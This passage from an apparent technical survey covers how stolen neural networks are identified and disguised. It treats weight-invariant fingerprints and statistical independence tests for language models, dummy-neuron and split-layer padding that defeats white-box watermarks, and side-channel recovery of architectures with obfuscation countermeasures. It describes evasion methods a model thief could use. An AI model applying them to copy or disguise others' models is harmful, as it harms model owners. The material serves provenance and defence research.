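An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under a given set of symmetries. In the two-neuron network, the length of a neuron's weight vector, multiplied by the neuron's output weight, is invariant under positive scaling. It is 5 for A and 10 for B in both the original and the disguised copy. An examiner can compare invariants without first working out how the thief disguised the model.

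In an attention head, the product of the query and key matrices is an invariant because M cancels:

(W_Q·M)·(W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ

The product of the value and output matrices, W_V·W_O, is invariant for the same reason. However, rotating the hidden state by Q changes the query–key product to Qᵀ·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Q. There are two common ways to remove this effect.

One way to cancel the rotation is to multiply by E, the table that turns tokens into their first hidden states. The rotation changes E to E·Q, so it cancels in the product E·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Eᵀ. Each entry of this product is roughly the score that the attention head would give a pair of tokens, ignoring their positions and the normalisation. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, fixes the order of the rows and columns.

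The other way is to keep only the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions. Rotating or shuffling the rows or columns does not change them. *Ghost in the Transformer* applies this idea to invariant products of attention matrices. Singular values are compact, but they discard all information about direction, so different matrices can have the same singular values.

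A canonical form is possible for transformers too. An examiner can rotate the hidden state so its axes line up with the main directions of E, and then split each head's query–key product into two matrices by a fixed rule. With rotary encoding, the examiner can remove the remaining freedom to rotate and scale pairs by making the first row of each pair in W_Q equal to (1, 0), provided that row is not zero. These steps become unstable if two main directions have nearly equal strength, and they cover only the known symmetries.

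### Matching neurons after further training

If the thief has also fine-tuned the model, the two networks' canonical forms and invariants no longer match exactly. The examiner can still align the networks by looking for the pairing of neurons that makes them most similar.

Suppose fine-tuning has changed the disguised copy's weight vectors from (0, 1) and (6, 8) to (0.1, 1) and (6.2, 7.9). Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and is 1 for an exact match. The similarities are:

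| | (0.1, 1) | (6.2, 7.9) |
|---|---|---|
| A: (3, 4) | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| B: (0, 2) | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Pairing A with the second vector and B with the first gives the highest total. For larger layers, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best complete pairing in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

Reordering one layer of a deep network changes how the next layer's weights should be compared, so in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa matched one layer at a time and cycled through the layers until the pairings stopped changing. They aligned image networks that had started from different random weights. If the networks were wide enough, the average of two aligned networks performed about as well as either one.

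*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* added rotations and the matrices M and N to the alignment. After this alignment, weighted averages of two independently trained vision transformers performed nearly as well as the original models, and so did weighted averages of two GPT-2 language models.

Unrelated networks can also be aligned, so a good alignment does not prove theft. A test of origin has to show that the match is closer than independent training would produce.

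### The first fingerprints for language models

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, found that the direction of a model's weights, treated as one long vector, hardly changes once pretraining has converged. Training a model to move away from that direction damaged it. But shuffling or rotating the weights changes the direction without damaging the model, so their method, HuRef, uses three invariants: the query–key product, the value–output product and a product of two feed-forward matrices, each multiplied on both sides by the token table. HuRef also turns the result into a picture of a dog, so that people can judge by eye whether two models are related.

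Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared the raw weights with HuRef's invariants. A cosine similarity near 1 indicates a related model:

| Change to the model | Raw weights | Invariants |
|---|---|---|
| All shuffles combined, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| All shuffles combined, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B trained on 13 billion more tokens | 0.93 | 0.46 |
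| Llama-2-7B trained on 500 billion more tokens | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Shuffling had no effect on the invariants, but they were much more sensitive to further training. One likely reason is that each invariant multiplies several matrices, so it combines the changes in all of them.

An attacker can also evade HuRef without any training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) rotated the hidden state and replaced the learned factors in the normalisation layers with new ones, adjusting the weights to compensate. The model's output stayed the same, but HuRef's invariants changed because their formulas leave out the normalisation factors. The similarities fell to between 0.03 and 0.16 for disguised copies of Llama-2-7B and two of its fine-tuned versions, compared with about −0.01 to 0.13 for independently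 trained models.

The examiner can probably fix this weakness by multiplying the normalisation factors into the neighbouring weights before computing the invariants, so that both the new factors and the rotation cancel. Still, the weakness shows that an invariant protects only against the changes its designers considered.

### Testing whether two models are independent

A similarity score does not measure how often unrelated models would score as high. Zhu and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether two models are independent, which they define as having started training from separate random weights, even if both used the same data.

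The basic test works because the original order of the neurons is arbitrary. If two models are independent, shuffling the first should not make it systematically more or less similar to the second. The test shuffles the first model 99 times and measures its similarity to the second each time. If the unshuffled version is more similar to the second model than all 99 shuffled ones are, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that independent models would produce such a result 1% of the time.

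A faster version matches each neuron in one model to a neuron in the other and checks whether matched neurons tend to have the same position. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest value the number format could hold. The related models included Llemma, whose training continued from Llama 2 for another 750 billion tokens. The same test showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2-70B.

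A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning, because the matched numbers then no longer agree. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a robust test for gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has both gate and up weights:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record the gate result and the up result of every neuron.
2. Match the neurons of the two models using only the gate results.
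3. Match them again using only the up results.
4. Measure how well the two pairings agree.

If one model descends from the other, the gate and up pairings should link the same neurons. Shuffling preserves this agreement because each neuron's gate and up weights have to move together. Rotations of the hidden state cancel out, leaving the gate and up results unchanged, and positive scaling does not affect cosine similarity. For independent models, the two pairings should agree only by chance.

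The robust test detected all the related pairs among the 21 models, as well as the rotated copies that had evaded HuRef. On the 141 independent pairs, its p-values were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. However, the test has no mathematical guarantee, and Zhu and colleagues could not list every disguise that a thief might use. Reversing the signs of all the up and down weights, for example, doesn't affect the output but makes the cosine similarity between matching results from the up weights negative, so the test as described might miss the match. Ignoring the sign of the similarity should fix this.

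To simulate a more determined thief, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced its feed-forward layers one at a time with layers twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test still linked every new layer to Llama 2. The weakest result, about 10⁻²⁶, came from a layer that imitated the original badly. This fits the uniqueness theorems, although they apply only to exact copies. A layer that closely reproduces another's function may have to learn similar neurons.

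The test can also compare individual layers. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning, or removing parts of, Llama 3.1-8B. The test matched all 28 layers of the smaller model to layers of the larger one, even though pruning had narrowed the feed-forward layers from 14,336 neurons to 8,192.

### Recovering the disguise itself

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, try to reconstruct how the thief changed the weights. Their method, MDIR, starts with the two models' token tables, E and E′. If the thief rotated or shuffled the hidden state, E′ should be close to E·Q for some orthogonal matrix Q. A standard matrix calculation gives the best-fitting Q, and the Hungarian algorithm then finds the permutation closest to it.

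The closeness of Q to this permutation is a single number, c, which equals the width n of the hidden state if they match exactly. The method estimates the p-value as

p ≈ n!·exp(−c²/2)

The exponential term is the estimated chance that a random Q would come this close to one particular permutation. The factor n! corrects for choosing the best of all n! permutations. Because c² grows faster than the logarithm of n!, even a partial match in a wide model gives a tiny p-value.

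In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer and a token table filled with zeros, then continued its training. After 1.64 billion tokens, MDIR found no significant link to the original model. After 3.28 billion, the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and MDIR correctly matched 828 of the 896 positions in the hidden state. By 4.82 billion it matched all of them, evidently because the other layers had forced the new table back into the old arrangement.

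Adding random noise to the token table did not help a thief either. Noise as large as the weights reduced Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but c stayed at 99.8% of its maximum.

MDIR handles shuffling combined with scaling, but Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that it may miss other combinations. A random rotation is a likely example because it is not close to any permutation, so c would be small and the p-value insignificant. The Q from the first step would still turn one token table into the other almost exactly, so an examiner could notice the copy by checking the remaining error.

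### How strong is the evidence against a determined thief?

Several newer methods have perfect scores, but mostly on ordinary related models. MDIR classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of model origins on which HuRef reached 99.2%. According to Zhang and Goldstein, none of the models in LeaFBench has disguised attention layers. Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, reported perfect results on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs after six kinds of further training. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) used the singular values of gate matrices to separate 29 pairs perfectly. An adapted version of HuRef also separated them perfectly. The study left fine-tuning by an adversary for later work.

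Some fingerprints are designed to recognise models from the same series even if they differ in size, and these are easier to evade. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), for example, measures the overall magnitude of each weight matrix and compares how it varies from layer to layer. Shuffling does not change this pattern, but a thief could distort it by enlarging the queries and shrinking the keys by different amounts in different layers.

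Comparing the hidden states that two models produce avoids most problems with symmetries, but can make unrelated models look alike. Tang and colleagues tested REEF, a method of this kind, on 672 pairs of unrelated models, and it classified every pair as related at the usual threshold. Part of the problem was the similarity measure, which gave two unrelated sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976 when each set had 200 samples of 8,192 numbers. A correction reduced this to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven independently trained models had an average similarity of 0.69, probably because training on similar data leads to similar hidden states.

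Tang and colleagues instead measure how strongly each layer changes the hidden state. Their method correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, and shuffling barely affected it. They also attacked it by fine-tuning two models to look different on a set of test texts. The similarity fell almost to −1 on those texts but stayed above the 0.5 threshold on the owner's private set, so the defence depends partly on keeping the owner's texts secret. The attack ran for only 1,000 training steps.

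Even a convincing match does not show who copied whom. The tests of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhang and Goldstein cannot determine whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. They also require the suspect's weights, which a thief can keep hidden by offering the model only as an online service. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the suspect's outputs instead, but it requires the owner's training data and takes substantial resources to run.

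## Do dummy neurons and split layers hide the original network?

Shuffling and rescaling leave the number of neurons and layers unchanged. An owner can change these numbers by inserting neurons or layers that have no overall effect. Yan and colleagues call such neurons dummy neurons. An attacker who holds all the weights can remove the common kinds of inserted neurons and layers with simple arithmetic, though some kinds are harder to find.

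### Neurons that have no effect

The two-neuron network from the earlier examples is

y = 1·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 5·ReLU(2x₂)

As before, neurons A and B compute 7 and 2 for the input (1, 1), and the answer is 17. The owner can enlarge the hidden layer in several ways without changing any answer:

- Add a neuron with the weight vector (5, 0) and the output weight 0. For the input (1, 1) it computes 5 and contributes 5 × 0 = 0.
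- Add a neuron with the weight vector (0, 0) and the bias 3, which always computes 3. If its output weight is 2, it adds 6 to every answer, and an output bias of −6 cancels this.
- Add two neurons that both have the weight vector (4, −3), with output weights 2 and −2. They always compute the same number, so their contributions cancel.
- Split A into two neurons that both have the weight vector (3, 4), with output weights 4 and −3. Together they contribute 4 × 7 − 3 × 7 = 7, as A did.

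In a deeper network, each neuron has one outgoing weight for every neuron in the next layer, and the sums must be correct for each of these weights separately.

Farrugia-Roberts (2023) explains in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* that there are essentially only three ways to add a single neuron to a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer without changing its function. The new neuron has zero output weight, is constant, or comes from splitting an existing neuron. The owner creates the cancelling pair by combining two of these methods, first adding a neuron with zero output weight and then splitting it.

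### Split layers, identity layers and padded kernels

To split a layer, the owner replaces its weight matrix with two matrices whose product is the original, with no activation function between them. The weight matrix of the hidden layer above, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 2), is the product of a matrix P with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and a matrix R with rows (−1, −2) and (4, 2). For the input (1, 1), P gives (1, 2), and R turns this into (7, 2), the same results as before.

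The attacker only has to multiply P by R, because all of the infinitely many possible pairs of factors have the same product. If the two layers have biases p and r, the combined layer has the bias pR + r. Designers sometimes factor a matrix to use fewer weights. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but factoring it through 64 intermediate numbers reduces that to 98,304. An attacker who multiplies such factors together can check the rank of the product and factor it again.

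An identity layer passes on its input unchanged. After a ReLU layer, the owner can follow it with another ReLU, which also changes nothing because its inputs are never negative. A less obvious version uses a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (3, 0), which turns the hidden results (7, 2) into (4, 21). The owner then changes the output weights from 1 and 5 to 2.5 and ⅓, and the answer is still 10 + 7 = 17. Such layers may confuse an observer who sees only the program's timing, but an attacker who can read the weights will notice that none of them is negative. The extra ReLU therefore has no effect, so the attacker can remove it and multiply the layer's matrix into the next one.

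The owner can also pad convolutional layers. Each neuron in such a layer, usually called a channel, slides a small grid of weights called a kernel across the image. In one dimension, the kernel (1, 2, 1) applied to the pixels 2, 5 and 4 gives 2 + 10 + 4 = 16. The owner can enlarge this kernel to (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) and add a blank pixel at each end of the row without changing the results, but an attacker can trim the zeros.

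Yan and colleagues hide the zeros by splitting the channel that feeds the kernel. For example, one copy of the channel can feed the kernel (4, 3, 1, 0, −2) and the other (−4, −2, 1, 1, 2). Neither kernel has zeros at its ends, but they add up to (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), so merging the copies restores the zeros.

### Reducing the network again

Suppose the owner adds the zero-weight neuron and the cancelling pair, splits A, and then shuffles and rescales the layer. The disguised network has six neurons instead of two. To reduce it, the attacker first rescales every weight vector to length 1, as in canonicalization:

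| Weight vector | Output weight | Vector after scaling | Output weight after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −6) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 10 |
| (6, 8) | −1.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | −15 |
| (0, 2) | 5 | (0, 1) | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (4, −3) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | −10 |
| (3, 4) | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 20 |

The attacker then merges neurons with the same scaled vector by adding their output weights. The output weights of the two neurons with (0.8, −0.6) add up to 10 − 10 = 0, so the attacker deletes both, along with the neuron whose output weight was already 0. The two with (0.6, 0.8) merge into one with output weight 20 − 15 = 5. This leaves (0.6, 0.8) with output weight 5 and (0, 1) with output weight 10, which is the canonical form of the original network. The attacker handles biases and constant neurons as in canonicalization.

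Farrugia-Roberts (2023) proved in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, this kind of reduction always reaches a minimal network if it also merges neurons with exactly opposite weights and biases, by subtracting their output weights. With sorting, the running time for h neurons grows only as h log h. The minimal network may be smaller than the one the owner trained, because training can also produce redundant neurons, but it computes the same function and is therefore just as useful to a thief.

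*Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives the same merging rule for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The rule alone does not always reach the smallest ReLU network, however. For example, the following six neurons always add up to zero, although no two of their weight vectors point in the same direction:

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 0

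They cancel because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which turns the three pairs into x₁, −x₂ and −(x₁ − x₂). The attacker can find such groups by comparing breaklines, the lines along which neurons switch between inactive and active. Neurons with opposite weight vectors and biases share a breakline, and in this example the bends they create along each line cancel. *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (2021) shows that the smallest network for a function needs about one neuron for each remaining breakline.

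### Why the attacker starts at the front

*DeepAbstract* (2020) proves that merging duplicates is safe in a deep network too. If two neurons in a layer always compute the same number, keeping one and adding the other's outgoing weights to its own leaves the network's output unchanged.

But the owner can use dummies in one layer to hide those in the next. Suppose two duplicate neurons in the second layer each receive neuron A's output with weight 6. If the owner splits A into two copies, the first duplicate can receive their outputs with weights 4 and 2 and the second with weights 1 and 5, since both pairs add up to 6. The duplicates still compute the same number, but their weight vectors no longer match.

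Yan and colleagues therefore insert dummies from the last hidden layer to the first. The attacker removes all the padding in one pass from the first hidden layer to the last. Merging the copies of A restores the weight 6 in both second-layer neurons, which then match again.

Language models would need a different merging rule. In a gated feed-forward layer, neurons with the same gate vector can cancel even if their other weights do not match in pairs. For example, three neurons that share a gate vector and have up vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and down weights 4, 4 and −4 together contribute nothing, because 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4(x₁ + x₂) = 0. An attacker can take the outer product of each neuron's up vector and down weights, then add the resulting matrices for all neurons that share a gate vector. The rank of the sum is the number of neurons the group needs, which is zero in this example.

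### Dummy neurons against watermarks

Yan and colleagues showed how a thief could use dummy neurons against white-box watermarks, which are messages the owner can read only with access to the model's weights or internal results. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, for example, the owner averages the weights of one convolutional layer, multiplies the averages by a secret matrix, and reads the sign of each result as one bit. Adding neurons changes the number of weights, so the owner can no longer do the multiplication.

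The attack uses three kinds of dummies:

- NeuronZero inserts neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.
- NeuronClique inserts a group with equal incoming weights, whose outgoing weights add up to zero.
- NeuronSplit replaces a neuron with several copies, whose outgoing weights add up to the original's.

For the last two, the thief draws the free weights at random from a distribution like the model's own. The thief then rescales the members of a group so that they look different, and shuffles them across the layer. None of these steps requires training or data.

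The team tested nine published watermarking schemes, five of which hide the message in weights, two in activations and two in special "passport" layers. The attack did not change the measured performance of the models, which included image classifiers, an image generator and a captioning model. A wide residual network, for instance, scored 91.55% before and after.

Eight of the nine verification procedures could not run on the enlarged models. Yan and colleagues added a repair step, which deleted the neurons with the smallest weights until the models were back to their original size. Dummies making up less than 5% of the neurons still removed the watermark in most cases. When they added 50% dummy neurons to a model protected by DeepIPR, the message "this is my signature" turned into gibberish, with 51.25% of its bits wrong. A scheme that stores a QR code in the pattern of removed weights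 held up better after the repair step.

Two general methods for detecting outliers often found the NeuronZero dummies but were less successful with NeuronSplit. Yan and colleagues reported in their conference slides that this kind of detection was about 50% accurate. A verifier who knew how the attack worked removed every dummy by going through the network from front to back and merging neurons with proportional weight vectors.

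The watermarks were still unreadable after the removal. Their error rates, rescaled so that anything above 50% counts as a failed verification, ranged from 51.79% to 62.37%. The verifier had recovered the right neurons but not their original scale or order, which were needed to read the watermarks. Copying the network requires neither, so dummy neurons can defeat a watermark without protecting the network from theft.

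### Stronger padding and automatic removal

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the attack and introduces a tool, CANON, to reverse it. The stronger attack adds several kinds of dummy neurons one after another. It also handles networks with branches, where all the layers that receive the same channels must change together.

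CANON looks for dummies mainly by their behaviour:

1. Run the model on a set of test inputs and record when each channel is active and how strongly.
2. Group channels that are active on exactly the same inputs, and keep only those whose strengths and weights are also proportional.
3. Add up the outgoing weights of each group, adjusted for scale. If the sum is close to zero in every layer that receives the group, delete the group. Otherwise, merge it into one channel.
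4. Rewrite all the receiving layers to match.

The team tested CANON on four image networks with the same nine watermarks and five versions of the attack, which added 20% or 50% more channels. In every run, the recovered watermarked layers matched the originals apart from order and scale. Recovery typically took around ten seconds. When a model had no dummies, CANON left it intact.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as 100% recovery of the watermarks, but that figure depends on having a clean copy of the model to restore the order and scale. Without one, the watermark readers mostly did little better than chance. On one network after a mixed attack, eight of the nine schemes had similarity scores between 0.48 and 0.61, where guessing gives about 0.5. When the attack added zero-weight channels but left out the deliberate shuffling and scaling, seven of the nine scores rose above 0.9. Shuffling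 and scaling evidently kept the watermarks unreadable after the dummies were removed.

More padding also burdens the defender more than the attacker, because the disguised model has to do the extra computation every time it runs, while the attacker has to remove the padding only once. If each of three rounds adds 50% to the width of every layer, the layers become about 3.4 times as wide, and the weight matrices between them grow about elevenfold.

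Neither team tested a transformer, and CANON treats attention and LayerNorm as barriers that it does not rewrite.

### When reduction is harder

The simplest way to interfere with merging is to add noise. Suppose the owner splits A into two copies with output weights 4 and −3, then changes the second copy's weight vector from (3, 4) to (3.01, 4). The vectors no longer match exactly, so the attacker has to merge neurons that are only similar. For the input (1, 1), the noisy pair contributes 4 × 7 − 3 × 7.01 = 6.97. If the attacker keeps either vector and gives it output weight 1, the result is 7 or 7.01, which is almost the same.

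Larger output weights make a merging mistake more damaging, but they also magnify the owner's noise. With output weights of 1,000 and −999, the same change would make the pair contribute −2.99 instead of 7. The owner must then keep the noise tiny, which makes the copies easy to recognise. Szentannai and colleagues' delicately balanced obfuscation has a similar weakness. If its extra neurons are exact splits and cancelling groups, an attacker can merge them before changing any weights. Retraining the enlarged network might let the copies drift further apart, but it would require more computation, and the extra neurons might become useful to the network.

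Finding the best way to merge similar neurons can be hard in principle. Farrugia-Roberts proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tanh network can be reduced to a given size when each weight may change by at most a fixed amount, so no known method solves every case quickly. A fast greedy method starts a group with one neuron and adds every later neuron that lies close enough to it. If three neurons differ only in their biases, which are 0, 1 and 2, and the limit is 1, the method groups 0 with 1 and leaves 2 on its own, even though all three could be merged by moving their biases to 1.

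This result offers an owner little security because it concerns the worst case, and Farrugia-Roberts cautions that networks in practice may be easy. The attacker also does not need the smallest network, since a few leftover dummies only waste some computation. Approximate merging can even come with a guarantee. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) presents a method that replaces neurons that have similar outputs with a constant and tracks the largest error this could cause.

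A deep network can contain dummy neurons that can't be found by comparing neurons within a single layer. Suppose two first-layer neurons compute a = ReLU(z) and b = ReLU(z + 1). Since a is never larger than b, a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(a − b) is never active, so the owner can give it any outgoing weights without changing the network's output. Its incoming weights look ordinary. Farrugia-Roberts notes that nobody had catalogued all the redundancies between layers. An earlier method by Serra and colleagues (2020) removes some of them from deep ReLU networks, but only guarantees the same outputs for inputs within a chosen range.

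An attacker can instead run the model on typical inputs and delete neurons that are never active. This may remove a real neuron that responds only to rare inputs, so the pruned model might not match the original on those inputs.

Some dummy neurons cancel only on typical inputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* points out that weights can change freely in directions that never occur in the data. For example, if x₁ always equals x₂, the weight vectors (3, 4) and (7, 0) give the same results, so two neurons with these vectors and output weights 2 and −2 cancel. For the unusual input (2, 1), they contribute 20 − 28 = −8. CANON would keep this pair because the weight vectors are not proportional. An attacker who only needs the model to work on typical inputs can delete both neurons anyway.

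## Can extra layers hide the architecture from someone who sees only a running program or an app?

Padding might work better against an attacker who sees only how long a program takes and how much memory it uses, because merging duplicate neurons and multiplying split layers back together requires reading the weights. Automatic tools look for weights in the model file, so the owner of an app can also move them elsewhere. In both cases, the protection depends on what the attacker can measure while the network runs.

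### How timing and memory traffic reveal the layers

A GPU runs a network as a series of operations, such as a convolution or a ReLU. Each operation reads data from memory, computes and writes its results back. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can reconstruct most of an image network's architecture from traces of this activity. The attacker has physical access to the device and picks up its electromagnetic emissions or taps the connections between the processors and the memory. Encrypting the data does not prevent the attack, because the attacker uses only the timing, the amount of data and, with a tap, the memory addresses.

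The full attack has three steps:

1. Work out the order of the layers. A model of the kind used for speech recognition converts the measurements of each operation into a sequence of layer types.
2. Work out how the layers connect. If an operation reads from an address that an earlier one wrote to, the attacker links the two layers.
3. Estimate the sizes of the layers. ReLU operations fetch over 98% of their input from main memory, so the amount they read is close to the size of the previous layer's output.

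For example, if a ReLU operation reads 65,536 numbers and the image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, the convolution before it has 65,536 / (32 × 32) = 64 channels. Several combinations of sizes may fit the measurements, in which case the attacker picks one.

The speech model helps because different types of layer can leave similar traces. When Hu and colleagues classified each operation on its own, they got about 30% wrong. But designers arrange layers in familiar patterns. For instance, they rarely put a fully connected layer straight after a convolution. A model that had learned such patterns from thousands of randomly generated networks made about a third as many errors.

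The usual measure of success is the layer error rate, which is the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the guess, divided by the true number of layers. A guess that leaves out one layer of a five-layer network has a rate of 1/5 = 0.2. DeepSniffer's rate was 0.017 for VGG19, a simple chain of layers, and 0.040 for ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers. It rose to 0.144 for a large NASNet with many branches. Random noise of up to 30% in the measurements raised the average rate only to 0.16. But Hu and colleagues read the measurements from the GPU's own performance counters instead of a physical probe, so an attack on a real device would be harder.

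They then used the inferred architecture to fool the victim, a ResNet-18. They trained substitute networks with that architecture and altered images until the substitutes gave a chosen wrong answer. The same images fooled the victim 75.9% of the time. The success rate was 43% with substitutes from other members of the ResNet family, and between 14.6% and 25.5% with substitutes from unrelated families.

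### Padding that corrupts the trace

Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, built a tool that changes the trace without changing the network's answers. Four of its eight changes mainly disguise the sequence of layers:

| Change | What it does | Extra time for the affected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Splits a convolution into two or four smaller ones | 21–49% |
| Selective fusion | Stops the compiler from merging a convolution with the operations after it | 14–15% |
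| Deepening | Adds a layer that passes on its input unchanged | 39–89% |
| Skipping | Adds the output of an all-zero layer to the existing output | 70–130% |

The other four disguise layer sizes. The tool can duplicate channels, pad convolution kernels with zeros, add zeros to a layer's results, or change how the GPU divides a computation into blocks.

Applying every change to every layer would make the network far too slow, so the owner sets a limit on the slowdown and the tool searches for the best combination of changes within it. The tool uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful candidates. To score a candidate, it runs an attack like DeepSniffer and measures the attack's error and the network's slowdown.

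With a 2% slowdown, the layer error rate for ResNet-18 reached 2.44, and the attack's guess would have needed 44 corrections. The rate can exceed 1 because the guess may contain many more layers than the real network. In a separate test that slowed one convolution layer by 2%, the attack guessed 207 input channels and 93 output channels instead of 64 and 128, a total relative error of 143/64 + 35/128 ≈ 2.51.

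These figures describe an attacker who trained only on ordinary networks. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker also has a copy of the obfuscation tool. Such an attacker can disguise thousands of random networks and train a translation model to turn the disguised sequences of layers back into the originals. The attacker then reads the target network's disguised sequence from the trace and translates it with this model.

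Translation reduced the average layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 random networks disguised by NeurObfuscator, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four standard image networks. The translator works without the weights because NeurObfuscator tends to make the same changes in similar places.

Ahmadi and colleagues responded with ReDLock, which applies randomly chosen changes to each layer. It generates 20 disguised versions and keeps the one with the highest error. Translation only reduced the error rate for random networks from 0.74 to 0.60. But the disguised standard networks took about twice as long to run as the originals, compared with 1.37 times under NeurObfuscator.

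They also tested whether the recovered architecture helped an attacker fool a VGG-11 network. Substitutes with NeurObfuscator's disguised architecture succeeded only 0.3% of the time, while those with the recovered architecture succeeded 75% of the time. A public ResNet-34 succeeded 88% of the time without any information from the trace. The attacker in this experiment would have done better to ignore the hardware and try several public architectures, so the 0.3% rate is little evidence of how well the disguise protected the network.

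### A wrong architecture can be a good one

A thief who wants an accurate model does not need the owner's exact architecture. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) therefore argued in *ObfuNAS* that errors in the thief's guess at the architecture do not measure protection. In their example, a network classified small photographs with 77.2% accuracy. A disguise chosen to look as different as possible had an architecture that reached 93.02% when trained from scratch, so a thief who copied the disguise would get a much more accurate network than the owner's.

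Li and colleagues left this test for later work, and ObfuNAS bases its search on it. For each possible disguise, it estimates the accuracy an attacker would reach by training the disguised architecture on similar data. It then chooses the disguise that gives the attacker the lowest accuracy while staying within a limit on extra computation.

Besides widening and deepening layers, ObfuNAS makes changes meant to hinder an attacker's training. For example, it can replace average pooling, which averages neighbouring pixels, with a 3-by-3 convolution whose weights are all 1/9. The owner sets these weights directly, but an attacker who trains the network from scratch may not find them. ObfuNAS can also add a shortcut between two layers and multiply its contribution by zero. The attacker sees the shortcut but not the zero, and so trains a network in which the shortcut interferes.

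Zhou, Ren and Xu compared the two tools with no limit on extra computation, leaving out NeurObfuscator's changes to fusion and scheduling. The accuracies, in per cent, include these:

| Network to protect | Original | Trained from ObfuNAS disguise | Trained from NeurObfuscator disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, small | 84.61 | 82.65 | 87.11 |
| NAS-Bench-101, medium | 89.63 | 87.02 | 91.73 |
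| NAS-Bench-101, large | 93.67 | 92.94 | 93.53 |
| NAS-Bench-301, largest | 94.69 | 93.68 | 95.65 |
| AlphaNet, smallest | 77.78 | 77.41 | 77.96 |

NeurObfuscator often helped the attacker, while ObfuNAS usually hindered the attacker somewhat. For the medium network, ObfuNAS increased computation by 14%, while NeurObfuscator more than quadrupled it. ObfuNAS had almost no effect on the AlphaNet networks, probably because their skip connections make larger versions easy to train.

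Zhou, Ren and Xu consider even one percentage point of accuracy important, because architecture designers compete over such margins. But the largest loss was 2.6 points, so every surrogate trained from an ObfuNAS disguise would count as a successful theft under the five-point criterion that researchers have used to judge stolen language models. A careful attacker could probably do better by leaving out suspicious shortcuts, training several simplified versions and keeping the best.

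Ahmadi and colleagues got a different result for NeurObfuscator. Their disguised VGG-11 stayed at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, through all 30 rounds of training. The original architecture reached 70%, and the recovered one came within 1.4% of that. VGG-11 has no skip connections, so the extra layers may have made it much harder to train. The original's 70% is also low for this task, which suggests a better training method might have worked on the disguised version. Whether a disguise hinders retraining therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and the attacker's skill.

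### Hiding the boundaries in hardware

Software changes only replace one visible architecture with another. Che and Wang (2022), in *DNNCloak*, proposed changing the AI accelerator itself, so that the traffic between the chip and its memory gives a misleading picture. They assume that the attacker cannot look inside the chip. The design has several parts:

- The chip divides each convolutional layer into smaller parts. Each part reads the previous part's output, so the boundary between them looks like a boundary between layers.
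- It keeps a randomly chosen share of each layer's results on the chip. The visible traffic then understates the size of the layer.
- It adds dummy memory accesses during pooling. Without them, pooling layers made about 32 accesses per millisecond and convolutional layers about 95, which gave the boundaries away.
- It scrambles memory addresses, so that a jump to a new region no longer marks the start of a new layer.

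The first of these changes has a large effect on an attacker who takes the trace at face value. Che and Wang trained versions of AlexNet, an early image network, on photographs in 100 classes:

| Average number of parts per layer | Architectures consistent with the trace | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | 5.53 × 10⁸ | 43.56% |
| 16 | 8.94 × 10¹⁰ | 11.56% |
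| 32 | 1.28 × 10¹³ | 0.91% |

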